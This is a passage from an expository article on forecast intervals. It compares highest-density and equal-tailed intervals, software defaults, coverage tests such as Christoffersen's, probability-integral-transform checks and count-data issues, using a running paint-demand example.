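| 1,000 | 97.6–99.6% | 95.1–96.3% | 100% |

With 100 draws, the calibrated window must include every draw, so it is the same as the Wilks interval. With more draws it is somewhat conservative, because k is set for the worst possible choice of window, which is usually not the shortest one. The calibrated window was still shorter than the Young–Mathew interval in 36 of the 54 combinations with an asymmetric distribution.

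The share for Young–Mathew fell below 95% in nine combinations, by at most 0.9 percentage points. This is weak evidence against the method, because a share estimated from 1,000 samples has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

For independent draws from a continuous distribution, the guarantee seems to follow from k in a few steps, but De Leon and colleagues still list a finite-sample proof for their exact window as an open task. They also leave open how to calculate k exactly (they currently estimate it by simulation), how the window behaves in large samples, and how to extend the method to regression and to models that change over time. They do not study correlated draws or counts.

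The guarantee covers only the error from using a finite number of draws. If the paint model is wrong, an interval that holds 95% of the model's predictive distribution may contain far fewer than 95% of actual outcomes. Correcting that requires observed outcomes.

### Software defaults

Two analysts with the same draws can report different intervals because their software has different defaults. The ArviZ package has been downloaded 75 million times, according to *ArviZ* (Martin, Abril-Pla and colleagues, 2026). Before version 1.0, it showed a 94% highest-density interval by default. Its developers chose 94% as a reminder that any single level is arbitrary.

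Older ArviZ summary tables labelled the ends of the 94% highest-density interval "hdi_3%" and "hdi_97%", which look like quantiles but are not. A GitHub user showed this with an exponential distribution, whose true 94% highest-density interval has no probability below its lower end and 6% above its upper end.

PreliZ, a companion package to ArviZ, instead uses an 89% equal-tailed interval by default, as its page *Global Settings* shows. According to mmm-framework's *Source code for mmm_framework.utils.arviz_compat*, which works around changes in ArviZ, version 1.0 of ArviZ changed how its highest-density interval function handles a plain table of draws with one row per chain. The old version pooled the chains, while the new one treats each row as a separate batch, so the same function can give different results.

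In bayestestR, the general function *ci* returns a 95% equal-tailed interval unless the user requests another type, such as a highest-density interval or Spin. Its function for highest-density intervals also defaults to 95%. The developers have changed the default level before, and they ask users in a package notice to set it explicitly. Gelman thinks equal-tailed intervals are fine as Stan's automatic output, with the shortest interval available on request.

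For the paint, the older ArviZ default gives an interval from 2.5 to 227 litres and the PreliZ default gives 19 to 231 litres. The upper ends are almost the same, and demand exceeds each in a little under 6% of weeks. Demand falls below the ArviZ interval in 0.1% of weeks and below the PreliZ interval in 5.5%.

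## Reasons to choose one interval over the other

Many analysts use whichever interval their software gives by default, but the two suit different uses. The main reason to choose the highest-density interval is which values it contains, and the reason to choose the equal-tailed interval is what its endpoints mean.

### Keeping the most probable values

The 95% equal-tailed interval for the paint forecast runs from 12.1 to 278.6 litres, so it excludes 10 litres and includes 250, although the density at 10 is nearly five times the density at 250. A highest-density interval never excludes a value while including one with lower density, so it always contains the mode. An equal-tailed interval can miss the mode.

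The Bank of England relied on this property when it began publishing its inflation forecasts as a "fan chart" in 1996. According to Britton, Fisher and Whitley's *The Inflation Report projections* (1998), the darkest band was the 10% highest-density interval around the mode, the Bank's central projection. Each pair of lighter bands added another 10% of the probability until the fan held 90%.

Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, drew an alternative fan from equal-tailed intervals, which he thought gave a better picture of how far the risks lay on the upside. He also objected that the Bank's choices implied an all-or-nothing loss, under which all forecast errors are equally bad, whatever their size. He considered this unrealistic for inflation.

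The two fans differ most near the centre. The Bank's distribution joins halves of two normal curves at the mode. If the mode is 2.5% inflation, with a spread of 1 point below it and 1.5 points above, the darkest band runs from 2.4% to 2.7% in the Bank's fan and from 2.7% to 3.0% in an equal-tailed one. The 90% ranges are much closer, at 0.9% to 5.0% and 1.0% to 5.1% respectively.

This example is more skewed than the Bank's forecasts usually were. Its mean exceeds its mode by 0.4 points, whereas the average gap was 0.075 points in the 22 one-year-ahead forecasts that Wallis (2004) examined in *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties*. Aikman and Barwell (2026) report that the Bernanke Review of the Bank's forecasting has since recommended retiring the fan chart.

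### A peak at the boundary

Liu and colleagues prefer the shortest interval most strongly when the density peaks at the edge of its range. Their main example is a hierarchical model of experiments in eight schools, which includes a parameter for the standard deviation of the true treatment effect between schools. This parameter's posterior density is highest at zero, which would mean the treatment works equally well in every school. The 95% equal-tailed interval leaves 2.5% of the probability below its lower end, so it excludes zero and the values just above it, even though the density is highest there.

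An equal-tailed interval for a continuous, non-negative quantity excludes zero whatever the data, so the exclusion is not evidence that the schools differ.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, chose the shortest interval for a similar reason. They reanalysed a study of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, in which 50 of 3,330 people, or 1.5%, had tested positive. In earlier trials, the test had wrongly given a positive result for 2 of 401 samples known to be negative. Its actual false positive rate might therefore have been high enough to account for most of the 50 positives. The posterior for the share of people infected extended down to zero, and the shortest 95% interval was 0 to 1.8%.

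The choice of interval probably mattered little here. A reader commenting on *Shortest posterior intervals* guessed that the equal-tailed interval would have been about 0.1% to 1.9%. The original study's interval, before adjusting for the make-up of the sample, was 1.1% to 2.0%. Most of the change at the lower end came from allowing for uncertainty about the test. In their second example, a set of skewed parameters from a social network model, Liu and colleagues prefer the shortest intervals but say the differences are not large.

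Many forecasts of sales or rainfall avoid the boundary problem because they give zero itself a positive probability. If the probability of a week without sales is more than 2.5%, the 0.025-quantile is zero, so the 95% equal-tailed interval starts at zero.

### Changing the scale

An equal-tailed interval carries over under any increasing change of scale. Demand is below 12.1 litres exactly when its logarithm is below the logarithm of 12.1, so the two events have the same probability, and the ends of the interval on one scale convert directly into the ends on the other. Density doesn't carry over in this way, because a non-linear change stretches some parts of the range more than others. (Changing litres to gallons stretches every part equally and does no harm.)

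The lognormal forecast with σ = 1 gives these 95% intervals:

| Interval | Computed on the original scale | Computed on the log scale and converted back |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed | 0.141 to 7.10 | 0.141 to 7.10 |
| Highest-density | 0.026 to 5.19 | 0.141 to 7.10 |

The forecast is normal on the log scale, so its highest-density and equal-tailed intervals coincide there. Two forecasters can therefore agree on every probability but publish different highest-density intervals if one models the logarithm and the other models the outcome itself.

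For the paint, computing the highest-density interval on the log scale instead of in litres moves most of the misses from above the interval to below it. In litres, the interval is 2.1 to 238, with almost all of the excluded 5% above it. On the log scale, the long tail is on the left, and the interval converts back to 15 to 320 litres, with 3.8% below it and 1.2% above.

Scale dependence weakens the argument that highest-density intervals contain the most probable values. Whether 10 litres is "more probable" than 250 depends on whether the forecaster compares strips of equal width in litres or in log litres. In the discussion of *Shortest posterior intervals*, Carpenter said he disliked highest-density intervals because they depend on the scale, even though he had just used the shortest interval in the antibody paper. The antibody paper switches to equal-tailed intervals for a graph on the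 log scale, where zero is no longer a boundary. Brehmer and Gneiting also count it in favour of equal-tailed intervals that they carry over from one scale to another. They also cite the lack of a scoring function that would generally reward forecasters for reporting their true shortest interval.

Liu and colleagues accept that their interval depends on the scale, but reply that an interval always serves a purpose. This is a good reply when the purpose is known. If the merchant pays for shelf space by the litre, a shorter interval in litres saves money, but a shorter one in log litres does not. The reply works less well for published forecasts. One reader of a share price forecast may care about the price and another about the percentage return, and neither scale is the correct one. Gelman's view, in the same discussion, was that Bayesian theory does not justify interval summaries of any kind,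 "so it's all about communication".

Counts are an exception. The probability of twelve orders is the same whether the forecaster records 12 or its logarithm, so the set of most probable counts is the same on every scale.

### When one kind of miss costs more

If the merchant stocks paint up to the top of the 95% interval, the shop runs out in 2.5% of weeks with the equal-tailed interval and in 4.9% with the highest-density interval.

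Neither rate is necessarily right for the merchant. If a litre short costs nine times as much as a litre left over, stocking one more litre is worthwhile as long as demand has more than a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding the current stock. The best stock is therefore the 0.9-quantile, 194 litres. The top of the equal-tailed interval would be the best stock if a litre short cost 39 times as much as a litre left over, and the top of the highest-density interval would be best if it cost about 19 times as much.

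The figure of 39 holds for every continuous forecast, but the figure of 19 is specific to the paint's distribution. A merchant who stocked many products up to the tops of their highest-density intervals would run out of products with symmetric forecasts in 2.5% of weeks and products with exponential forecasts in 5%, without having chosen to treat them differently.

McDonald, Thamotheram and colleagues (2016) consider a central bank that publicly comments on the risk of inflation exceeding the top of its target range. They assume that high inflation does less harm when people expect it, so a missed warning increases the harm. If a 95% equal-tailed interval lies entirely below the top of the target range, the probability of exceeding the target is at most 2.5%. For a 95% highest-density interval in the same position, the upper limit on that probability is 5%.

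Highest-density intervals have an advantage when missing outcomes in the short tail does the most harm. Suppose the wait for a bus is exponential with a mean of 40 minutes. The 95% highest-density interval starts at zero, but the equal-tailed interval starts at one minute. A passenger who relied on the equal-tailed interval and arrived a minute late would miss the bus one time in forty.

### Forecasts with two peaks

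The builder is equally likely to want about 80 or about 500 litres. The 95% equal-tailed interval and the shortest single interval both run from 47 to 533 litres, so a reader could wrongly conclude from either that 300 litres is a reasonable figure to plan for. The two-piece highest-density region avoids this fault because it leaves out 300 litres.

*Highest-density forecast regions for nonlinear and non-normal time series models* proposes highest-density regions for forecasts from such models. Rob Hyndman's 2014 R-bloggers post, *Visualization of probabilistic forecasts*, shows an example for a time series of blowfly numbers. After the first ten steps, the forecast distributions have two peaks and the 50% region splits in two.

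However, a highest-density region can leave out a peak. If the bulk order has a probability of only 3%, the 95% region runs from 34 to 126 litres and excludes that order. The equal-tailed interval runs from 41 to 481 litres, which reaches the bulk order but again includes the empty middle. It is also unstable, because its upper end would fall to 131 litres if the bulk order's probability were 2%. A merchant in this situation should look at a plot of the whole forecast, which several readers of *Shortest posterior intervals* recommended in place of any interval.

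Simulation noise can also split a highest-density region into separate pieces. Liu and colleagues point out that a small sample makes it hard to tell whether a distribution has one peak, which is partly why they estimate a single shortest interval.

### Measuring uncertainty by the size of the region

The same reasoning can produce a single number for a forecast's uncertainty. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (Goring, Paoletti and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the size of the highest-density region, which for a single outcome is its total length. The local measure uses the size at one nominal level, and the global measure averages the size over all levels.

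They argue that variance depends on things that may have little to do with how concentrated a forecast is. If the builder's larger order were 1,000 litres instead of 500, the standard deviation of the forecast would rise from 211 to 460 litres, but the region would still be 157 litres long. Variance can also be infinite or undefined, as it is for the Cauchy distribution, even though some Cauchy forecasts are plainly more concentrated than others.

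They object to differential entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the density, because it is sensitive to the tails and can be negative. The paint forecast has an entropy of 5.5 when demand is measured in litres and −1.4 when it is measured in thousands of litres. The length of a region also depends on the units, but it is never negative.

Goring and colleagues want a measure that never falls when probability moves from high-density to low-density values and flattens the curve. Variance doesn't meet this requirement, because it falls when probability moves from two distant peaks into the gap between them. Variance and global QUEST can therefore rank forecasts in opposite orders. The U-shaped Beta(½, ½) has a variance of 0.125, against 0.05 for the hump-shaped Beta(2, 2), but its global QUEST value is slightly lower, at 0.363 against 0.375. A merchant whose losses grow with the size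 of the error would have good reason to prefer variance here.

Goring and colleagues tested the measures by selective prediction, in which a model makes predictions only for the cases it ranks as most certain. Errors on those cases should be low if the measure is good. They simulated data with normal, skewed and two-peaked outcomes, trained an ensemble of ten models to predict the mode, and repeated each experiment 20 times. The versions of QUEST in this test multiply the size of the region by a penalty for the gap between the model's forecast and the true distribution.

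Global QUEST beat variance, entropy and local QUEST in all three settings when every measure was calculated from the true distribution. Real forecasters never have the true distribution, and when the researchers replaced it with an estimate from the ensemble, global QUEST fell behind in the two settings with one peak and kept only a slight advantage in the setting with two peaks. The models also had to predict the mode, which favours a measure built around it. These results give forecasters little reason to replace variance when outcomes have a single peak.

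### Matching the interval to the decision

A highest-density region is the best choice when each unit of length carries the same penalty and all misses are equally bad. Suppose a team searching a river for a sunken boat needs a day for each kilometre. It has the best chance of finding the boat in a given number of days if it searches where the probability density per kilometre is highest, in separate stretches if necessary. Density is measured per kilometre because each kilometre takes the same time to search. The all-or-nothing loss that Wallis found unrealistic for inflation is realistic here.

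Equal tails are better when people will use the two ends separately, convert the forecast to another scale or compare it across products. They also suit decisions in which the loss from a miss grows with its distance from the interval, at the same rate on both sides. If both sides matter but one matters more, the forecaster can choose unequal tails, such as 4% below and 1% above. Some recalibration methods can control the two miss rates separately.

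Forecasters who publish for a wide audience seldom know how much their readers would lose from a forecast error. Wallis concludes that decision-makers generally need the complete distribution. A table of quantiles is a practical substitute, because readers can take an equal-tailed interval from it or pick the quantile that suits their own losses.

When only one side matters, a one-sided bound is simpler than either interval. A town deciding how high to build a flood wall doesn't need a lower limit on the river's level, and a merchant deciding only how much paint to stock doesn't need one on demand. The one-sided 95% bound for the paint is 237 litres, almost the same as the top of the highest-density interval, but its 5% risk of running out is explicit and stays the same on any scale.

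## Measuring coverage against the nominal level

For either kind of interval, a coverage test starts by scoring each past forecast 1 if the interval contained the outcome (a hit) and 0 if it did not (a miss). These scores, in time order, form the hit sequence, and their average is the empirical coverage.

Chance makes the empirical coverage vary even when every forecast is right. If N independent forecasts each contain the outcome with probability p, its standard error is

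√(p(1 − p)/N).

For the merchant's 200 weekly intervals at 95%, the standard error of the coverage is √(0.95 × 0.05/200) = 0.0154, or about 1.5 percentage points, so a sound model's measured coverage will usually fall between 92% and 98%. Reducing the standard error to half a percentage point would take 1,900 forecasts, or more than 36 years of weekly records.

### Overlapping horizons

The formula assumes independent hits, and forecasts that overlap in time break that assumption. Suppose each week the merchant forecasts total demand over the next four weeks. Consecutive totals share three weeks, so one very large order can cause four misses in a row. Askanazi and colleagues note that hits from correct forecasts made h steps ahead can depend on each other when they are up to h − 1 steps apart.

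If ρ₁ is the correlation between neighbouring hits, ρ₂ the correlation between hits two steps apart, and so on, overlap multiplies the variance of the empirical coverage by about

1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ₍h−1₎).

With correlations of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the factor is 2.7. The merchant's 200 forecasts therefore provide as much information as about 74 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.5 points. Keeping every fourth forecast removes the overlap but leaves 50 forecasts, with a standard error of 3.1 points.

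*Real-time VaR Calculations for Crypto Derivatives in kdb+/q* (2023) deals with a more extreme overlap in testing forecasts of value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small stated probability. The researchers made 413 one-day forecasts at hourly intervals over 19 days, so neighbouring forecasts shared 23 of their 24 hours. They split the forecasts into groups whose members were further apart in time, and noted that 24 groups, one for each hour of the day, would remove the overlap completely. Each group would then hold about 17 forecasts and, at a 95% level, average less than one miss, which is too few to test coverage.

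### Christoffersen's tests

Misses can also cluster because the forecaster ignores changes in volatility. Suppose forecast errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 in calm weeks and 2 in turbulent weeks, and the two kinds of week are equally common. An interval that always extends 3.3 either side of the point forecast covers 95% of outcomes on average, but 99.9% in calm weeks and 90.1% in turbulent ones. If turbulent weeks come in spells, the misses will cluster in those spells.

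Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most earlier work assumed errors of constant spread and tested only the average coverage. He proposed testing the rate of misses, their independence, and both together. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, give the formulas, which compare how well two assumptions explain the same sequence of misses. (They use "hit" for a miss, the reverse of the usage here.)

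1. **Rate.** Let m be the number of misses in N forecasts. If every forecast misses with probability π, the log-likelihood of the sequence is ln L(π) = m ln π + (N − m) ln(1 − π). The test statistic is 2[ln L(m/N) − ln L(α)], which grows as the observed miss rate moves away from α. For a correct forecast and a long record, it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.
2. **Independence.** Sort the forecasts by whether the previous one hit or missed, and calculate the miss rate in each group. The statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from using these two rates instead of a single common one. It has the same 5% threshold of 3.84.
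3. **Both together.** Compare the two separate rates with α itself. Provided that all three tests leave out the first forecast, which has no predecessor, this statistic is the sum of the other two. Its 5% threshold is 5.99.

Suppose the merchant has 10 misses in 200 weeks, exactly the expected number, but four of them came the week after another miss. If the record begins and ends with a hit, 10 weeks follow a miss and 189 follow a hit. The miss rate is 40% after a miss and 3.2% after a hit. The rate statistic is almost zero, but the independence statistic is 12.6, far above its threshold. The joint statistic is also 12.6, so the joint test rejects the forecasts as well.

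Such records occur in practice. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) evaluates 68% intervals from models that forecast several economic series from their joint past. Coverage for the US federal funds rate stayed close to 68% at every horizon, yet interest-rate forecasts often failed the independence test. At longer horizons, overlapping forecast periods would cause some clustering even if the forecasts were correct. Christoffersen and Pelletier describe a study by Berkowitz and O'Brien of six large US banks. The banks' losses exceeded their value-at-risk forecasts less often than expected, but these excess losses appeared to cluster, both over time and across banks. Clustering matters because several large losses in quick succession can bankrupt a bank.

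### What the tests can miss

With 200 forecasts of 95% intervals, the rate test accepts from 5 to 16 misses. Intervals with a true coverage of 92% would pass more than half the time, so unless the record is long, passing is weak evidence that the coverage is right.

The independence test compares each forecast only with the one immediately before, so it can fail to detect misses that recur every other week or gather loosely in one season. Christoffersen and Pelletier propose testing the time between misses instead, which should average 1/α forecasts, or 20 weeks at 95%. The chance of a new miss should also be the same however long ago the last one occurred. Their test fits a Weibull distribution to the gaps, which lets that chance rise or fall with time, and checks whether it stays constant. In their simulations of realistic risk models, tests based on these gaps detected faulty forecasts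 more often than the earlier tests. They also recommend simulating the test's thresholds, because the standard ones are unreliable when misses are rare.

Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, show that the independence test is inappropriate when volatility follows a regular cycle, such as one that repeats each trading day. They consider a modified version of the test and a regression-based test.

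Pooling many short series causes a different error. Suppose half of the merchant's products have intervals that miss 1% of the time and the other half 9%, with misses independent within each product. In the pooled record, the miss rate is 8.2% after a miss and 4.8% after a hit, because a miss is more likely to come from a badly forecast product. A long enough record would therefore fail the independence test even though no product has clustered misses.

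*Volatility in Prediction Markets* (2026) avoids this problem by counting consecutive misses within each contract and comparing the count with the number expected for that contract. When the researchers added a component that adjusts the interval to recent volatility, the measure of clustering shrank to about a fifth of its former size and became slightly negative, meaning that misses were a little more evenly spaced than chance would produce. Hourly coverage was 95.5%.

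### Coverage within groups

Correct conditional coverage is a stronger requirement than independence. It means that the probability of a hit is 1 − α given everything the forecaster knew when making the forecast. The joint test is usually called the "conditional coverage test", but it conditions only on whether the previous forecast missed.

In the earlier example, coverage was 99% in winter and 91% in summer. With 100 weeks in each season, that means 1 miss in winter and 9 in summer. The total of 10 matches the number expected at 95% coverage because the extra misses in summer offset the shortfall in winter. The 8-point gap between the seasons is about 2.6 times its standard error if both seasons had 95% coverage, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

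The forecaster must be able to identify the groups before seeing the outcomes. For example, among the weeks in which demand exceeded 300 litres, the paint's equal-tailed interval has zero coverage because its upper end is 279 litres, and this would be true even of a perfect forecast.

It is useful to group intervals by width, because the forecaster knows the width in advance. A model that exaggerates changes in volatility will make its wide intervals too wide and its narrow ones too narrow, and the two errors can cancel in the average coverage. Similarly, Lee (2026) argues in *Confidence as Forecast* that the nominal level is the best single forecast of whether a confidence interval contains a fixed parameter, but that in some models the interval's width shows that the probability is higher or lower.

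Using more groups shows more detail but leaves fewer forecasts in each. If the merchant divides 200 forecasts among four seasons, the standard error within each season is 3.1 points. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* (2023) applies Christoffersen's test to electricity prices separately for each hour of the day. With 24 tests at the 5% level, perfect forecasts would fail about one of them on average.

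### Lower and upper misses

Intervals with correct coverage in every group can still miss on the wrong side. Equal tails should give a miss rate of α/2 on each side, but the rates for highest-density intervals depend on the shape of each forecast. In 200 correct forecasts at 95%, the expected numbers are:

| Forecast | Equal-tailed: lower | Equal-tailed: upper | Highest-density: lower | Highest-density: upper |
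|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.7 | 9.3 |
| Paint | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| Exponential | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

When a forecaster's distributions change shape from week to week, the expected number of lower misses is the sum of each forecast's probability of an outcome below its interval. If the merchant issues 100 forecasts like the paint's and 100 normal ones, all with highest-density intervals, the expected counts are about 2.6 lower and 7.4 upper misses. The two tail probabilities can't be worked out from the endpoints alone, so the forecaster needs to record them with each interval.

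Equal-tailed intervals can be checked by how their misses split between the two sides. If the misses are independent, each should be equally likely to fall above or below the interval. With 10 misses, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 happens by chance 11% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 9 to 1 happens 2% of the time.

A November 2026 simulation study shows how easily a good overall figure can conceal lopsided misses. Galarza, Mercado Londoño and Lachos (2026), in *Parametric Modal SARIMA Models with Skewed Distributions*, generated seasonal series whose random shocks were skewed to the right. They fitted a standard seasonal model with normal errors (a Gaussian SARIMA) and their own version, which estimates the skewness and follows the mode rather than the mean. Because they had generated the data, they could calculate the true probability inside and on either side of each 95%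 interval, up to 12 steps ahead. With series of 1,000 observations, the results were:

| Model | Coverage | Lower misses | Upper misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian SARIMA | 95.1–95.7% | at most 1.4% | 3.5–4.7% |
| Modal SARIMA | 94.8–94.9% | 2.6% | 2.5% |

The Gaussian intervals' coverage was slightly above the nominal level, but outcomes fell above the intervals at least two and a half times as often as below them. The comparison favours the modal model because the data came from the kind of process it assumes. The modal model also needs enough data. With 200 observations and strong skewness, its coverage fell to between 88% and 90%.

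If the true rates were 1.4% of outcomes below the interval and 3.5% above it, a forecaster would need real outcomes for roughly 800 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance.

### Checking the whole distribution

Counting misses at one level uses little of the information in a forecast. An outcome just inside the interval counts the same as one at the centre, and coverage may be right at the 95% level but badly wrong at 50%. A forecaster who has kept the full predictive distribution can check every level at once.

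The usual tool is the probability integral transform, which replaces each outcome y by the probability that the forecast gave to values up to y:

z = F(y).

With posterior draws, z is approximately the share of draws at or below the outcome. If the forecast is continuous and correct, z is uniform between 0 and 1, because the outcome falls at or below the u-quantile with probability u. An outcome lies inside the 95% equal-tailed interval exactly when z is between 0.025 and 0.975. Other levels change only these cutoffs, so the same z values give the coverage of the equal-tailed interval at any level, as well as the shares of outcomes below and above it.

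A U-shaped histogram of z means that the forecasts are too narrow, and a hump-shaped one means that they are too wide. If the bars rise from left to right, outcomes tend to be higher than forecast. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) prove in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* that correct one-step forecasts also give independent values of z. They recommend plotting the autocorrelations of z and its powers next to the histogram.

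One of their examples shows why both plots are needed. They simulated 8,000 observations with the changing volatility typical of share returns, estimated the overall distribution from the first 4,000, and used it unchanged as the forecast for each of the remaining 4,000. The histogram was almost perfect, but the correlations showed that the forecasts did not account for the changes in volatility.

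The counterpart for highest-density regions is the content of the smallest such region that reaches the outcome. Harrison, Sutton and colleagues (2014), in *Validation of Bayesian posterior distributions using a multidimensional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, define it as the total probability of all values whose density is at least as high as the outcome's:

c(y) = ∫ f(u) du, over all u with f(u) ≥ f(y).

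With posterior draws, c is approximately the share of draws whose density is at least f(y). An outcome falls inside the highest-density region at level q exactly when c is at most q. If the forecast is correct, this happens with probability q, so c is uniform too. The argument fails if the density has flat stretches. For example, if a forecast is spread evenly over a range, every outcome in that range has c = 1. Harrison and colleagues add a correction for such cases.

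*Converting High-Dimensional Regression to High-Dimensional Conditional Density Estimation* (2017) plots the empirical coverage of highest-density regions against their nominal level, with a 95% error band at each level. Points near the diagonal indicate that the regions contain about the intended share of outcomes.

### Errors that the highest-density check cannot detect

Different outcomes can have the same content c, so c doesn't show whether demand was unusually low or unusually high. For the paint forecast, 4 litres and 200 litres have equal density, so c is 0.905 for both, whereas z is 0.003 for 4 litres and 0.908 for 200 litres.

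When the forecast is symmetric with one peak, this loses all information about direction. The smallest region that reaches y extends equally far on both sides of the centre, so its content is

c = |2z − 1|.

Values of z equally far above and below one half give the same c. If outcomes are consistently half a standard deviation higher than a normal forecast implies, the 95% interval covers 92.1% of them, the same share as if they were consistently half a standard deviation lower. The check can therefore detect a problem, but not whether the forecasts are too high or too low.

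Some directional errors leave no trace at all. Suppose the forecast is standard normal, but the actual outcome is always the larger of two independent standard normal draws. The probability that z is at most u is then u², since both draws must be that low. The probability that c is at most q is

((1 + q)/2)² − ((1 − q)/2)² = q,

so c is exactly uniform and the coverage is correct at every level. Yet 75% of outcomes are above the forecast median. At 95%, lower misses occur 0.06% of the time and upper misses 4.94%. A histogram of z would reveal the error at once, because its bars would rise steadily from left to right.

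For a single continuous outcome, z is therefore the better check, even if the forecaster publishes highest-density intervals. The content is more useful for several outcomes together, such as demand for two colours of paint, because cumulative probability is not uniquely defined in more than one dimension.

### Counts

When outcomes are whole numbers, a perfect forecast can fail the standard tests. Brehmer and Gneiting give an example in which the outcomes 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. An 80% equal-tailed interval should run from the 0.1-quantile to the 0.9-quantile, but neither is unique. The probability of an outcome of 0 is exactly 0.1, so both 0 and 1 qualify as the lower end, and 2 and 3 both qualify as the upper end for the same reason. All four resulting intervals are valid:

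| 80% equal-tailed interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 80% |
| 0 to 2 | 90% |
| 1 to 3 | 90% |
| 0 to 3 | 100% |

A forecaster who knows the true distribution and reports 0 to 2 will miss about 20 times in 200 forecasts, but the rate test compares that count with an expected 40. With exactly 20 misses, the test statistic is 14.7, so the test firmly rejects a perfect forecast, and more data makes rejection more certain. Brehmer and Gneiting also reject the idea of testing whether coverage is at least the nominal level, because such a test could never detect intervals that are much too wide.

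A better benchmark than the nominal level is the probability each forecast gave to its interval. The expected number of hits is the sum of these probabilities, which is 180 out of 200 for the interval from 0 to 2. Similarly, the expected numbers of lower and upper misses are the sums of the probabilities the forecasts gave to outcomes below and above their intervals. Lower misses are impossible when the interval starts at zero.

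The probability integral transform also needs an adjustment, because z can take only a few values. A common solution is to draw z at random between the probability of a count below the outcome and the probability of a count at or below it. In the four-value example, an outcome of 1 gives a z between 0.1 and 0.5. The resulting z values are uniform if the forecast is right.

In *Bayesian credible and prediction intervals for the two-parameter negative binomial (NB2) model*, Hasan, Murshed and Hasan (2026) measured the excess coverage by simulating counts from a negative binomial distribution, which allows more variation than a Poisson, and fitting the correct model to each sample. With a mean of 1 and 200 observations per sample, the 95% equal-tailed intervals for a new count covered 98.2–98.5% of outcomes across four degrees of variation.

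Rounding to whole numbers can explain this excess without any fault in the model. In one of the four cases, the probability of a count k is (½)^(k+1). The exact 95% equal-tailed interval runs from 0 to 5 and holds 98.4% of the probability, almost the same as the 98.5% coverage in the simulation. The highest-density region covers only the counts from 0 to 4 and holds 96.9%. The excess shrinks as counts grow and each value carries less probability. In separate simulations with mild extra variation, Hasan and colleagues found coverage of 98.2% at a mean of 1 and 96.0% at a mean of 10.

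Highest-probability intervals can have the opposite problem when the forecaster must estimate the model from a short series. *Coherent forecasting of NoGeAR(1) model* tests 95% intervals of this kind for four combinations of parameters:

| Length of series | Coverage one step ahead | Coverage two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78–90% | 85–91% |
| 300 | 88–91% | 91–94% |
| 500 | 91–94% | 93–94% |
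| 1,000 | 92–94% | 94–95% |

The researchers suggest that skewness may explain the slow improvement one step ahead. Errors in the estimated parameters seem a more likely cause, because a highest-probability interval from the true model contains at least 95% of the probability however skewed the forecast is. When counts are low, small errors can have a large effect on coverage. In the example with probabilities of (½)^(k+1), wrongly leaving the count of 4 out of the interval would reduce its coverage from 96.9% to 93.8%.

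## How length and coverage trade off

A forecaster can reach any coverage by making the intervals wide enough. If the merchant forecast demand of 0 to 10,000 litres every week, actual demand would almost never fall outside the interval, but the forecast wouldn't help the merchant decide how much paint to stock. A fair comparison of intervals has to include length as well as coverage.

### The price of coverage

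A forecaster can raise the level of a highest-density interval slightly by extending its ends. If the density there is f, a strip holding a small extra probability p is p/f wide, so the interval's length grows at the rate 1/f as coverage increases. Clémençon and Thomas (2017), in *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking*, prove this under mild conditions for highest-density regions in any number of dimensions. They also prove that the rate never falls as the level rises, because the region expands into areas of lower density.

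For the exponential distribution with mean 1, the highest-density interval is −ln α long and the density at its upper end is α, so the price is 1/α:

| Nominal level | Length | Cost of one more percentage point | Cost as a share of the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.10 | 4.3% |
| 95% | 3.00 | 0.20 | 6.7% |
| 99% | 4.61 | 1.00 | 22% |

For the paint forecast at 95% coverage, the highest-density interval lengthens by 12.3 litres for each added percentage point of coverage. The equal-tailed interval lengthens faster, by 13.1 litres per point, because half of the added probability has to come from the thin upper tail. Both figures are rates for small changes in coverage.

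Some guarantees require much longer intervals for this reason. Suppose a forecaster wants at least 95% coverage in every group that makes up a tenth or more of all cases, however someone later defines the groups. Intervals with 99.5% coverage overall would achieve this. They miss 0.5% of cases, so even if every miss fell in one such group, its miss rate would be at most 5%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows that a method that assumes nothing about the distribution can do little better. For the exponential, the guarantee would increase the interval's length from 3.00 to 5.30.

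### When the forecast is wrong

These prices assume that the forecast distribution is correct. Suppose a forecaster issues 95% intervals from an exponential with mean 1, but the true mean is different:

| True mean | Equal-tailed: coverage | Equal-tailed: lower misses | Equal-tailed: upper misses | Highest-density: coverage | Highest-density: upper misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95.9% | 3.1% | 1.0% | 97.6% | 2.4% |
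| 1.0 | 95.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 1.2 | 93.3% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 91.8% | 8.2% |

The highest-density interval loses more coverage than the equal-tailed interval when the forecaster underestimates the long tail. Its upper end is at 3.00, where the density is twice as high as at 3.69, the upper end of the equal-tailed interval, so a longer tail than forecast pushes more outcomes past it. The equal-tailed interval also regains some coverage because fewer outcomes fall below its lower end, while the highest-density interval starts at zero and has no outcomes below it to regain.

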